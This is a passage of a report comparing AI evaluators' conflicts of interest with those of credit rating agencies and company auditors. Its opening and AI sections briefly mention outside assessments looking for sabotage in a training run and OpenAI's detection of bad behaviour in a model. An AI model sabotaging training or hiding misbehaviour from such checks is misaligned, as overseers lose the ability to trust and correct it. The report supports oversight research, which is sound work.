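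Nightingale's researchers think Apollo may be unable to reach a definite answer. If so, the limits OpenAI set will have shaped the result even if no one changes the report's text. A report that finds no evidence of sabotage in one part of one training run could be accurate and still reassure readers more than it should. Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work therefore matters a great deal, as does its willingness to use that right before the project ends.

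OpenAI has defended the programme by pointing to the lack of standards for such work. Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are well chosen and the investigations worthwhile, particularly since nobody forced OpenAI to allow them. But he agrees with other critics that the programme falls short of what OpenAI had promised. METR's part is similarly narrow, because OpenAI lets it set its own priorities only within one large training run and the agreed access.

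### Shares and board seats

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has ties to two competing developers. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that a rival may therefore own part of a company that assesses OpenAI. Bak-Coleman also notes that the evidence does not establish whether Anthropic still holds its shares or has any control over Goodfire.

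Goodfire's ties to Anthropic and OpenAI could bias its assessments of OpenAI in different directions. It might be harsh about OpenAI to please Anthropic, but the possibility of being bought by OpenAI is a reason to be lenient. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's founders were not simply hoping to sell, although an offer of that size could come again.

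Goodfire's conflict of interest at OpenAI is less pressing than it first looks because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and OpenAI has good reason to want accurate results from a contractor that helps debug its training. So far, the case shows a commercial tie but no altered finding. The conflict would become more serious if OpenAI later used Goodfire's name to assure the public that a model was safe.

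Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, co-founded another evaluator, Gray Swan, which red-teams AI models. He joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and later became chair of its safety committee. OpenAI used Gray Swan's public attack contests to test o3-mini, which it released in January 2025.

OpenAI disclosed Kolter's role at Gray Swan when it announced his appointment. The tie matters more now that assessors can appeal to the safety committee about access and redactions, because a committee chair with an interest in one evaluator could settle disputes that involve its competitors. Kolter could step aside from such cases, and there is no sign that his two roles have affected a test result.

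### Moving between evaluators and developers

One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while working on the November assessment of the company. METR disclosed this in the report. It also answered "No" to a question about whether any evaluator was working for the developer at the same time. That answer was accurate because the voluntary standard METR was following covers only current jobs. Bak-Coleman regards the standard's omission of possible jobs as a glaring loophole.

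It's unclear how the job talks would have affected the evaluator. Someone hoping to work at Anthropic might avoid annoying its managers or try to impress them with careful work. Similarly, a finding that AI is doubling Anthropic's rate of progress alarms people who worry about losing control of AI, but it could please investors in a company preparing to sell its shares to the public. METR's disclosure is evidence of a tie, but the team's conclusion gives no clear sign of bias either way.

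Under METR's own policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. Many people probably would, at least for the parts the job-seeker wrote. Removing the job-seeker from the team would have been a simple precaution if others could do the same work, but with so few specialists available, a replacement may have been hard to find.

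People also move from AI companies to evaluators. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI among other companies. Bak-Coleman notes that the report's checklist did not mention Cunningham's recent employment at OpenAI. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on whether AI can be used to persuade people, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated one of the models he had contributed to. Neither case includes evidence that the person's history changed the report's conclusions. A former employee may be loyal or resentful, may still own shares, and usually knows where to look for problems.

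The job market may have a wider effect than these named cases suggest. Developers can pay far more than nonprofits, so anybody at an evaluator might hope to work for a developer eventually, even if they haven't spoken to a recruiter. Disclosure can't capture such a vague hope. Banning evaluators from joining a company soon after assessing it could address the conflict, but would also make evaluators harder to recruit. OpenAI includes cooling-off periods in its rules for embedded assessors.

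### Donors who own part of the industry

Evaluators that refuse developers' money mostly rely on donations, and some of their donors have invested in developers. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces these links for the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR and Transluce. According to Bak-Coleman, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that inspect oil companies.

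Gyges argues more specifically that METR is tied to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large charity that supports work on AI risk. The charity's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the charity, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, the charity funded the organisation from which METR split off.

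METR has since mostly cut that tie, but it received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works in a shared research centre where some of those employees also have desks. Gyges credits METR for disclosing this, but argues that an accountant with similar connections would have to withdraw from an audit.

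Donors' investments in Anthropic are weaker evidence of evaluators' dependence than the company's control over access. Donors are only indirectly connected to any particular report, while Anthropic can immediately refuse an evaluator's request for access. Donors also have mixed motives, and those who fear AI catastrophe might welcome a harsh report even if it lowered the value of their investments. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable funds. That would reduce their personal gain, but the funds would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

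METR's published work doesn't obviously suggest that donations from Anthropic's investors have made it more lenient toward Anthropic than toward OpenAI. In May, METR said that Anthropic's risk report failed to support its conclusion, and in June it described OpenAI's detection of bad behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol as a reassuring sign. The comparison is rough because the two documents covered different questions under different terms. But critics who think the donors matter should be able to point to more lenient treatment of Anthropic, and so far they have only documented the connections.

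Bak-Coleman's point about public trust still holds despite this objection, because someone who learned of all these links could reasonably want a second opinion from someone without them.

### Two benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models. The organisations that run benchmarks also depend on developers. In two disputes, the evidence was unusually concrete because outsiders could compare scores.

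In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group, introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for the work. The funding became public in December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known that OpenAI was involved.

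Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and admitted it should have pushed harder for openness. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI had first reported. The gap could have arisen without any misconduct. OpenAI had released a different version of the model from the one it first tested, and may have given the earlier one more computing power. The set of problems had also changed.

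The tie between Epoch and OpenAI was concealed, and outsiders could not check the headline figure for four months. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the answers or that Epoch adjusted a score. Epoch has since explained who owns the problems and arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 of them from OpenAI, so that a model that had memorised the rest would do noticeably worse on those 50.

LMArena's favorable treatment of a few large developers clearly changed its published rankings. LMArena shows people two anonymous answers to the same question, asks which they prefer, and ranks models by the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that it had let these developers test many private versions of their models and publish only the scores they wanted. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

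Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when the versions of a model are equally good. If random variation in the votes typically moves a score by 10 points in either direction, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 20 points above its true level. Shopping among honest auditors creates the same problem, except that here the developer returns to one evaluator with a different version each time.

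LMArena replied that any developer could test versions before release, that its policy was public, and that lucky scores fade because it keeps collecting votes on released models. Continued voting is a good answer to the problem of luck, but it doesn't help if the developer publishes the score of a version that ordinary users never receive. In April 2025 Meta took second place with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

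LMArena said Meta had not followed the policy as LMArena intended, published the answers and votes so that people could judge for themselves, and tightened its rules. It did not accept the paper's broader claim that the leaderboard was unfair. The critics also had an interest in the ranking, since several of them worked at Cohere, whose models appear in it. Readers could see Meta's drop from second place to 32nd without having to decide whose motives were worse.

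LMArena began as a university project and is now a company that sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. It has tightened its rules on private testing, but it now has paying customers who want to rank well.

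## Did payment by issuers inflate credit ratings?

For about half a century, credit rating agencies have earned most of their revenue from fees paid by the companies they rate. Economists have used data on ratings, defaults and bond prices to estimate how far these fees distort the ratings. Most studies find that valuable clients get better ratings than they should. For ordinary corporate debt, the measured gain is well under one letter grade. Agencies made much larger errors in rating complex mortgage investments before 2008, though fees were only part of the reason.

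### How issuers came to pay

A credit rating is a letter grade that gives an opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The usual scale runs from AAA, the safest, through AA, A and BBB down to C, with D for borrowers that have already defaulted. Plus and minus signs divide most grades into smaller steps called notches. Bonds rated BBB- or better are "investment grade" and the rest are "junk". Many pension funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, so a better rating means the issuer (the company or bank selling the bond) finds more buyers and pays less interest.

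The credit rating business began in 1909, when John Moody published a book of letter grades for railroad bonds. Moody worked largely from public information, and no regulation depended on his grades. Even so, *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that investors demanded higher yields on bonds he graded lower than their market prices implied.

Investors paid for ratings until the 1970s. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Charging issuers lets an agency publish its ratings for free, but it also means the customer wants a high rating more than an accurate one.

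The four-year gap between the two switches created a natural experiment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise averaged about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category, and cut issuers' interest rates by roughly a tenth of a percentage point.

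This comparison can't show which agency's ratings were more accurate, and S&P may have been too strict before 1974. But S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade. An agency that was only correcting its strictness would have had no reason to treat those bonds differently.

### The mortgage ratings that failed

Issuer-paid ratings failed worst in structured products. To make one, a bank pools thousands of loans and sells claims on the repayments in layers, called tranches. Suppose a pool holds $100 million of mortgages and the bottom tranche is worth $20 million. If borrowers fail to repay $15 million, the owners of the bottom tranche bear the whole loss, and the owners of the other $80 million are still repaid in full. A pool of risky loans can therefore support a large AAA tranche, as long as the loans don't all default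 together. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) works the same way, and many CDOs held tranches of other mortgage deals.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash for the US government, reported that Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007. Mortgage defaults began to climb in 2006, and mass downgrades followed. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted more than 2,000 downgrades of structured products in November 2007 alone. 500 tranches fell more than ten notches, enough to turn AAA into junk. As the downgrades continued through 2008, more than 11,000 hit securities that had been AAA.

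Honest agencies could also have made terrible mistakes in rating structured deals. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024) lists mortgage fraud, careless lending and the short history of these products among the possible causes. Corporate bonds were fairly alike and had been through many recessions, while each structured deal had its own mix of risks. S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that virtually nobody had expected what was happening.

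*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compares one large agency's ratings with the output of the agency's own model to separate bad forecasting from favouritism. The model calculated how much of each CDO deserved an AAA rating, and the agency could then adjust the result. The paper's 2009 draft reports that 84% of the adjustments across 916 CDOs were upward. On average, the agency added 12.1 percentage points to the share of a CDO rated AAA.

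The weakest deals gained the most from the agency's adjustments. In the fifth of CDOs for which the model allowed the least AAA debt, it allowed 42.6% on average and the agency granted 69.4%. In the fifth for which the model allowed the most, the agency added almost nothing. Legitimate considerations, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses, did not explain the pattern. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, which suggests that the agency's staff were not adjusting for real strengths that the model left out.

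The agency also departed from its published standards. Of the AAA-rated CDOs that closed before April 2007, only 1.4% met its stated AAA limit on the chance of default, and most of the others met only the AA limit. Griffin and Tang estimated that without the adjustments and the looser limit, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average.

These figures are strong evidence of inflation but weaker evidence about its cause, because every CDO issuer paid for its ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, came closer to the cause by comparing assumptions within one agency. The division that issued ratings used more favourable assumptions than the surveillance department, which monitored the deals afterwards and had different financial incentives. The CDOs that benefited most from the difference were more likely to be downgraded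 later.

Investigators found little sign of deliberate fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reviewed more than two million of the agencies' emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. In the most famous, an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The agencies took the scarcity of such emails as proof of their integrity. But one would also expect few such emails if most analysts had come to believe in the ratings their employers needed.

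### Favours for valuable clients

An agency rating a structured deal typically got its full fee only if the issuer used the rating, though it sometimes received a smaller fee for abandoned work. Banks also had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the likely rating before they asked for it. If a bank and an agency couldn't agree, the bank could go to another agency.

If agencies inflate ratings for fear of losing business, they should inflate them most for the issuers that bring them the most business. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, tested this on 672 mostly European deals that Moody's, S&P and Fitch rated between 1999 and 2011. They converted each deal's ratings into the extra interest that investors normally demanded at those grades. They also controlled for overdue loans, cash reserves, insurance and lasting differences between issuers.

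When an issuer gave an agency one standard deviation more business, the extra interest implied by the agency's ratings was lower by 41% of the sample average. If the average were 1 percentage point, the favoured issuer's ratings would imply about 0.59 percentage points. Some of this gap may exist because issuers gave more work to agencies whose honest methods suited their deals. The gap was widest for deals with many tranches, where outsiders would find favouritism hardest to spot, and during the boom of 2004 to 2006, when few defaults exposed bad ratings.

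Agencies also sell advice to the companies they rate. India made agencies disclose this income from 2010, and Baghai and Becker (2018) used the disclosures in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* to study its effect on ratings. Companies that bought advice had ratings about three notches better than other companies in their industries, mostly because strong companies buy more advice. When different agencies rated the same company in the same year, the agency that sold it advice rated it only 0.3 notches higher.

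That remaining gap is small but seems undeserved. Among companies with the same rating, those that bought advice defaulted more often over the next year, and those that paid more defaulted more often still. Internal barriers between the agencies' rating and consulting businesses evidently did not remove the bias. The effect may once have been larger, since the disclosure rule could have discouraged some favours before the study began. However, an earlier study of a small US sample found no clear link between an issuer's fees and its rating.

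Individual analysts have their own reasons to please an issuer. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied analysts who left an agency to work for a company they had rated. Using other agencies' ratings of the same companies as a benchmark, they found that these analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, but did not inflate the ratings of other companies.

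The hope of a better job can also improve an analyst's work, because banks want to hire people who are good at judging risk. Theory alone can't settle which effect is stronger, as the economist Elisabeth Kempf explains in *The Job Rating Game* (2019), her summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. She studied 245 Moody's analysts, 27% of whom later joined banks that underwrote securities. Those who joined banks were more accurate overall, but ProMarket, an economics publication, reports that their ratings of their future employers' securities got worse in their last year at Moody's. These results suggest that barring analysts from rating a likely employer would do more good than discouraging all such moves.

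### Competition between agencies

Before the crisis, many politicians and regulators thought that ratings would improve if Moody's and S&P had more rivals. Fitch's growth made it possible to test this. Its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, and it grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this variation in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* to check whether Moody's and S&P behaved differently where Fitch had a larger share.

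Where Fitch had a larger market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched bond yields less closely. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In industries where Fitch's share was small, junk-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade ones, compared with only 2.2 times as likely where its share was large.

Becker and Milbourn suggest that a good reputation is worth protecting only if it brings large profits later, and that a new rival shrinks those profits. Shopping for the best rating is a less natural explanation, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly every corporate bond that Fitch did. But the result is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after accounting differently for unobserved differences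 between industries. Competition may therefore not have harmed corporate ratings, but neither study gives evidence that it improved them.

The evidence on CDOs is also mixed. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated by only one agency, particularly S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, which fits the idea that issuers shopped around and kept only the favorable rating. However, *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. It also found that an agency raised its ratings above its model's results when its competitor used more lenient assumptions.

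The two studies measured different outcomes, and issuers may have shopped for favorable ratings while agencies copied each other's leniency. If agencies copy each other, a rule requiring two ratings protects investors less than it appears to, because the second agency wants the same issuer's business.

### Payment by investors

A rival that earns nothing from the issuer might have a better effect. Egan-Jones, a small US agency, built its business on selling ratings to investors. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...*, compared S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones started covering them. Afterward, S&P's ratings responded more to changes in the companies' credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information.

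Xia's finding supports having some investor-paid raters, but not necessarily replacing the issuer-pays model altogether. Qin and Zhou (2025, *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*) found that corporate bond ratings from S&P, which issuers pay, were stricter and more accurate than those from Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Fitch, which issuers also pay, was more lenient than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Differences between agencies with the same business model therefore mattered at least as much as the model itself.

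An investor who owns a bond gains from an upgrade, and one betting against it gains from a downgrade. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which three accounting researchers gave business students the output of a rating model and told them what position an important client held. The students rated companies higher when the client owned the investment and lower when the client was betting against it. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated.

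When the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones in January 2013, it said that the rating agency had falsely denied knowing its subscribers' positions, and that its founder, Sean Egan, had learned of a subscriber's position at least three times. The SEC did not need to show that this had changed any rating. In June 2022 it brought another case, finding that sales considerations had influenced Egan while he was helping to rate a client, and that the agency had kept rating another client that supplied at least a tenth of its revenue, which the rules forbid. Egan-Jones paid a $1.7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

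Investor-paid agencies also struggle to earn enough. Bongaerts (2019), in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, models competition between issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies and finds that investor-paid ratings are more accurate but don't take over the market. One reason is that some investors benefit from the ratings without paying for them.

### When reputation was enough

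Before the crisis, the agencies argued that they would never inflate ratings because their reputations were worth more than any client. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) tested this argument with a model in *Rating the raters* and found that reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an agency earns $100 million a year, and leniency would raise its income from complex products by half. A scandal would cost it half its income from ordinary bonds, but the issuers of complex products wouldn't mind. If complex products bring in $10 million, leniency gains the agency $5 million and puts $45 million at risk, so even a modest chance of scandal should deter it. If they bring in $80 million, leniency gains it $40 million and puts only $10 million at risk.

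The real agencies moved toward the second case. In a summary of research on Moody's ratings, Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* reports that structured products were the agency's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008. These products also defaulted more often than other bonds of the same grade. A few banks issued most of them and kept returning to the same agencies. Thousands of companies issue ordinary bonds, so losing one corporate client rarely matters much to a large agency.

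Rating agencies' concern for their reputation has not removed the conflict of interest in ratings of ordinary corporate debt either. Some companies have loans whose interest rate rises if their credit rating falls. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies are slower to downgrade these companies when a downgrade would raise the company's borrowing costs, especially if the company is one of the agency's most profitable clients. This continued after the agencies' legal settlements with the US government, including S&P's for $1.375 billion in 2015.

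Defenders of issuer-pays can point out that even the failed ratings ranked securities roughly in order of risk. The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, notes that over ten years, mortgage securities and CDOs with higher ratings defaulted less often than those with lower ones. A rough ranking helps an investor choose between two bonds. It is much less useful to a pension fund that is allowed to buy any bond rated above a fixed cutoff, because the fund needs a given grade to mean the same level of risk every time.

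### The plan to assign raters

After the crisis, Senator Al Franken proposed that a public body, rather than the issuer, choose which agency gave a structured product its first rating. Congress put a version of the plan into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US financial reform that followed, but told the SEC to study it first. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15 Commerce and Trade*, the SEC "shall, by rule" set up an assignment system, but only as it finds necessary or appropriate. The law firm Chapman and Cutler explains in *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* that the SEC could also avoid the plan by deciding that another system would serve investors better.

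The SEC's staff reported to Congress in December 2012 without choosing a system. According to Orrick, another law firm, the staff weighed assignment against two alternatives: strengthening an existing programme that gives other agencies the information they need to rate a deal without being hired, and paying agencies in a way that rewards accuracy. The staff recommended a roundtable as the next step, and Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that they wanted more research before any decision.

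The roundtable took place on 14 May 2013. The SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable* page lists panels on the assignment system, unsolicited ratings and other ways to pay for ratings. The SEC never adopted the assignment system, so nobody knows whether it would have made American ratings more accurate.

Issuers still choose and pay their raters, and the SEC relies on rules that keep an agency's sales staff away from its analysts. In November 2022 the SEC charged S&P with breaking these rules. Over five days in August 2017, ten years after the mass downgrades began, S&P employees who managed the relationship with an issuer repeatedly tried to pressure the analysts rating its mortgage security.

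### How closely AI auditing resembles credit rating

AI auditing has several features that were associated with the worst credit ratings. A handful of frontier developers make up most of the market, so losing one could hurt an evaluator badly. Their models are complex and change every few months, which leaves evaluators with little history to learn from. The catastrophes that matter most are rare, so a mistaken clean report could go unexposed for years. The Indian evidence suggests caution about any evaluator that also sells a developer other services, even behind an internal barrier. The studies of departing analysts are relevant to evaluators who are discussing jobs with the company they are assessing.

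AI assessors and credit rating agencies are less alike in how they are paid. METR takes no fees from developers, and OpenAI says its payments to assessors never depend on their results, whereas agencies' pay for rating structured deals often depended on the issuer accepting the rating. AI developers also need a particular result less than issuers did. A bank could hardly sell a CDO without the right rating, but companies have released AI models without any outside audit. That difference will shrink if insurers, large customers or governments start to require a clean report.

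People also discover ordinary flaws in AI models faster than they discovered bad mortgages, because millions may use a model within days of its release. This gives evaluators some reason to be careful about common problems, but not about dangers that would appear only in unusual circumstances or inside the developer's own systems.

If payment biased AI auditors' reports as much as it biased credit ratings in India, nobody could currently detect it. Economists detected the Indian bias, which was 0.3 notches, because they had 26,760 yearly ratings of companies on a common scale and a record of which companies later defaulted. METR lists 15 model evaluations, and AI evaluators have no common scale and no equivalent of a default.

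## Did independence rules make company auditors more reliable?

Company auditors work under much stricter rules on conflicts of interest than AI evaluators do. Many of the American rules come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after Enron collapsed despite clean audit reports from Arthur Andersen. There is fairly good evidence that one part of that law, regular inspection of audit firms by an outside regulator, improves audits. Researchers disagree about whether restricting consulting or rotating auditors does, and several other rules have not been well tested.

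### Andersen's fees at Enron

Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, roughly $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting, according to a 2002 U.S. Senate report on the failures of Enron's board. Andersen also did Enron's internal auditing, the checks a company normally runs on itself. The chair of the board's audit committee, which oversaw Andersen's work, thought it was a benefit that Andersen helped design Enron's most complex deals from the start.

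Andersen therefore audited deals that Enron had paid it to help design. Some involved the Raptors, companies that Enron presented as protection against losses on its investments. The Raptors' main assets were Enron's own shares and contracts for more of them, so the Raptors would have little to pay with if Enron's share price fell. Andersen billed about $1.3 million for work on the Raptors. In 2001 Andersen concluded that the accounting method it had advocated for them broke the rules. The correction cut Enron's shareholders' equity (its assets minus its debts) by $1.2 billion.

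At a meeting in February 2001, people at Andersen estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year and judged the risks manageable, according to Fox News (2015). A month later, after Enron asked it to, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, from his role overseeing the client. When a senator asked the audit committee's chair whether he had ever known auditors to admit that they were too close to management, he said no: "They would not last very long if they did that."

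Andersen's chief executive denied that the fees had made his firm less vigilant, according to the magazine CFO. Enron supplied less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of more than $9 billion, which gives his denial some support. But Enron mattered far more to the Houston partners who ran the audit. This one case also cannot show that consulting was the problem, because even without consulting work Andersen would have had $25 million a year in audit fees to lose.

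### The rules and the conflicts they address

The table lists the main rules now in force. The SEC writes the detailed US rules. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Sarbanes-Oxley created, inspects audit firms under the SEC's supervision.

| Rule | Conflict it addresses |
|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley bans auditors from selling audit clients certain other services, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems | The auditor checks its own work, or is lenient to keep consulting fees |
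| The lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave an audit after five years | Familiarity with the client, and reluctance to reverse one's own past decisions |
| A firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officer worked on its audit within the past year | Hope of a job with the client, and deference to former colleagues |
| Independent directors on the audit committee hire, pay and oversee the auditor | Managers choose the firm that checks them |
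| The SEC bans contingent fees | The auditor earns more for a particular conclusion |
| The SEC bans audit firms, and staff who could influence an audit, from owning the client's shares | The auditor gains when good news raises the share price |
| The PCAOB inspects audit firms | Nobody outside the profession checks the auditors |
| European Union law makes large companies change audit firms after ten years, though countries may allow up to 20 if the company invites new bids, or 24 if two firms share the audit | The renewal value of a long-standing client |
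| The international ethics code requires an outside review when a listed client supplies over 15% of a firm's fees for two years running, and normally requires the firm to resign after five | Dependence on one client |

The SEC wants auditors to be independent both in fact and in appearance (Ghosh, 2009), but a rule can make auditors appear independent without making them so.

### Consulting fees

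Researchers could not study consulting fees properly until 2001, when a new SEC rule made companies disclose what they paid their auditors. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, used these disclosures to look for signs that managers had manipulated profits. The signs were profits that only just beat expectations and large discretionary accruals, the unusual part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will pay their bills. Companies that bought more consulting from their auditors showed more of both signs, and companies that paid higher audit fees showed less.

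MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* reports that companies with unexpectedly high consulting fees did a little worse on the stock market the day investors learned about the fees. The researchers considered this "modest evidence" of concern about audit quality.

*Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) looked instead at going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive. It found no link between these warnings and consulting fees, audit fees or total fees. It attributes this to auditors fearing lawsuits and damage to their reputations more than the loss of a client's fees.

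Both results could be right, because consulting fees may affect auditors' small judgments more than major ones. A missing warning is easy to notice when a company goes bankrupt, but an overly generous estimate is hard to expose. However, companies that buy a lot of consulting may also be growing faster or changing more, which could produce Frankel and colleagues' result without any favouritism by auditors.

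Later research has not settled the matter. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* also found no link between consulting fees and warnings at struggling manufacturers, though manufacturers that paid more for their audits were more likely to get a warning. In Australia, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found fewer warnings where consulting fees were higher. Biswas, Griffin and Lont, in *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality*, found the same for the period around when Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, using a method meant to reduce measurement error. Fewer warnings do not necessarily mean worse audits, since an auditor who also advises a company may know better whether it will survive.

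*Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* points out that a finding of no effect may also mean the measure was too crude. Suppose a study covers companies that should have received 200 warnings, and consulting leads auditors to withhold one in 20 of them. Chance alone could easily move the total by 14 in either direction, so researchers would struggle to notice the 10 missing warnings.

The case for the ban depends less on these studies than on the danger of auditors checking their own work. A consulting contract to design a deal like the Raptors is worse than an equally large contract for routine advice, but comparing total fees doesn't distinguish between them. The ban is also incomplete, because auditors can still sell most tax advice if the audit committee approves.

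### Rotation and job offers

Evidence from China gives some support to partner rotation. Auditors there had to give the government a record of the corrections they required in clients' draft accounts. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found more corrections in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner may have become stricter because a successor was about to see the work.

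American evidence is less encouraging. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) used confidential PCAOB data in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*. They found little sign that audits got worse during a partner's five-year term or that a new partner brought a useful fresh look. After rotation, audit teams also worked longer hours for lower fees.

Changing the whole firm costs more because the new auditor has to learn the business. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that American companies were more likely to commit accounting fraud in the first three years with an auditor, and no more likely to do so after a long relationship. But no rule had forced those companies to change auditors, and a company with something to hide has more reason to change.

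Italy is a better test because it has long required listed companies to change audit firms. Auditors there served three-year terms and could serve at most three in a row. In *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (2016), Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta found that auditors insisted on more cautious accounts in the third term, when they could not be renewed. This fits the theory that the prospect of renewal makes auditors lenient. It also suggests that a nine-year limit leaves the incentive to be lenient in place for the first six years.

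Forced rotation also had drawbacks in Italy. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that new auditors charged about 16% less than normal in their first year despite working about 17% more hours. The auditors later raised their fees by more than enough to recover the discount, much as in DeAngelo's model of low-balling. Audit quality was lower in the first three years after a change. The PCAOB considered forced firm rotation in 2011 but later dropped the idea.

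The evidence on auditors who take jobs with clients also conflicts. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found larger unusual accruals at companies that had a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found no such problem among companies that hired finance executives from their auditors. The required one-year wait is also short. It would not have affected Enron's chief accounting officer, who joined from Andersen a decade before Enron collapsed.

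### Hiring, fees and shares

Making the audit committee responsible for the auditor weakens managers' power to punish the auditor for bad news. Carcello and Neal (2003), in *Audit Committee Characteristics and Auditor Dismissals Following "New" Going-Concern Reports*, found that companies were less likely to dismiss an auditor after a warning that the company might not survive when more of the committee's members were independent. Companies with independent committees may have been better run in other ways, but the finding concerns dismissal, the threat the rule is meant to reduce.

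In practice, managers have kept some of this power. Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright (2010) interviewed 30 experienced auditors for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era*, and many said that managers still had a strong influence on hiring and firing them. Directors can also have conflicts of interest. The U.S. Senate found that most of Enron's outside directors had financial ties to the company, including one who received $72,000 for consulting in 2000 on top of his board pay. Sarbanes-Oxley now forbids such payments to audit committee members.

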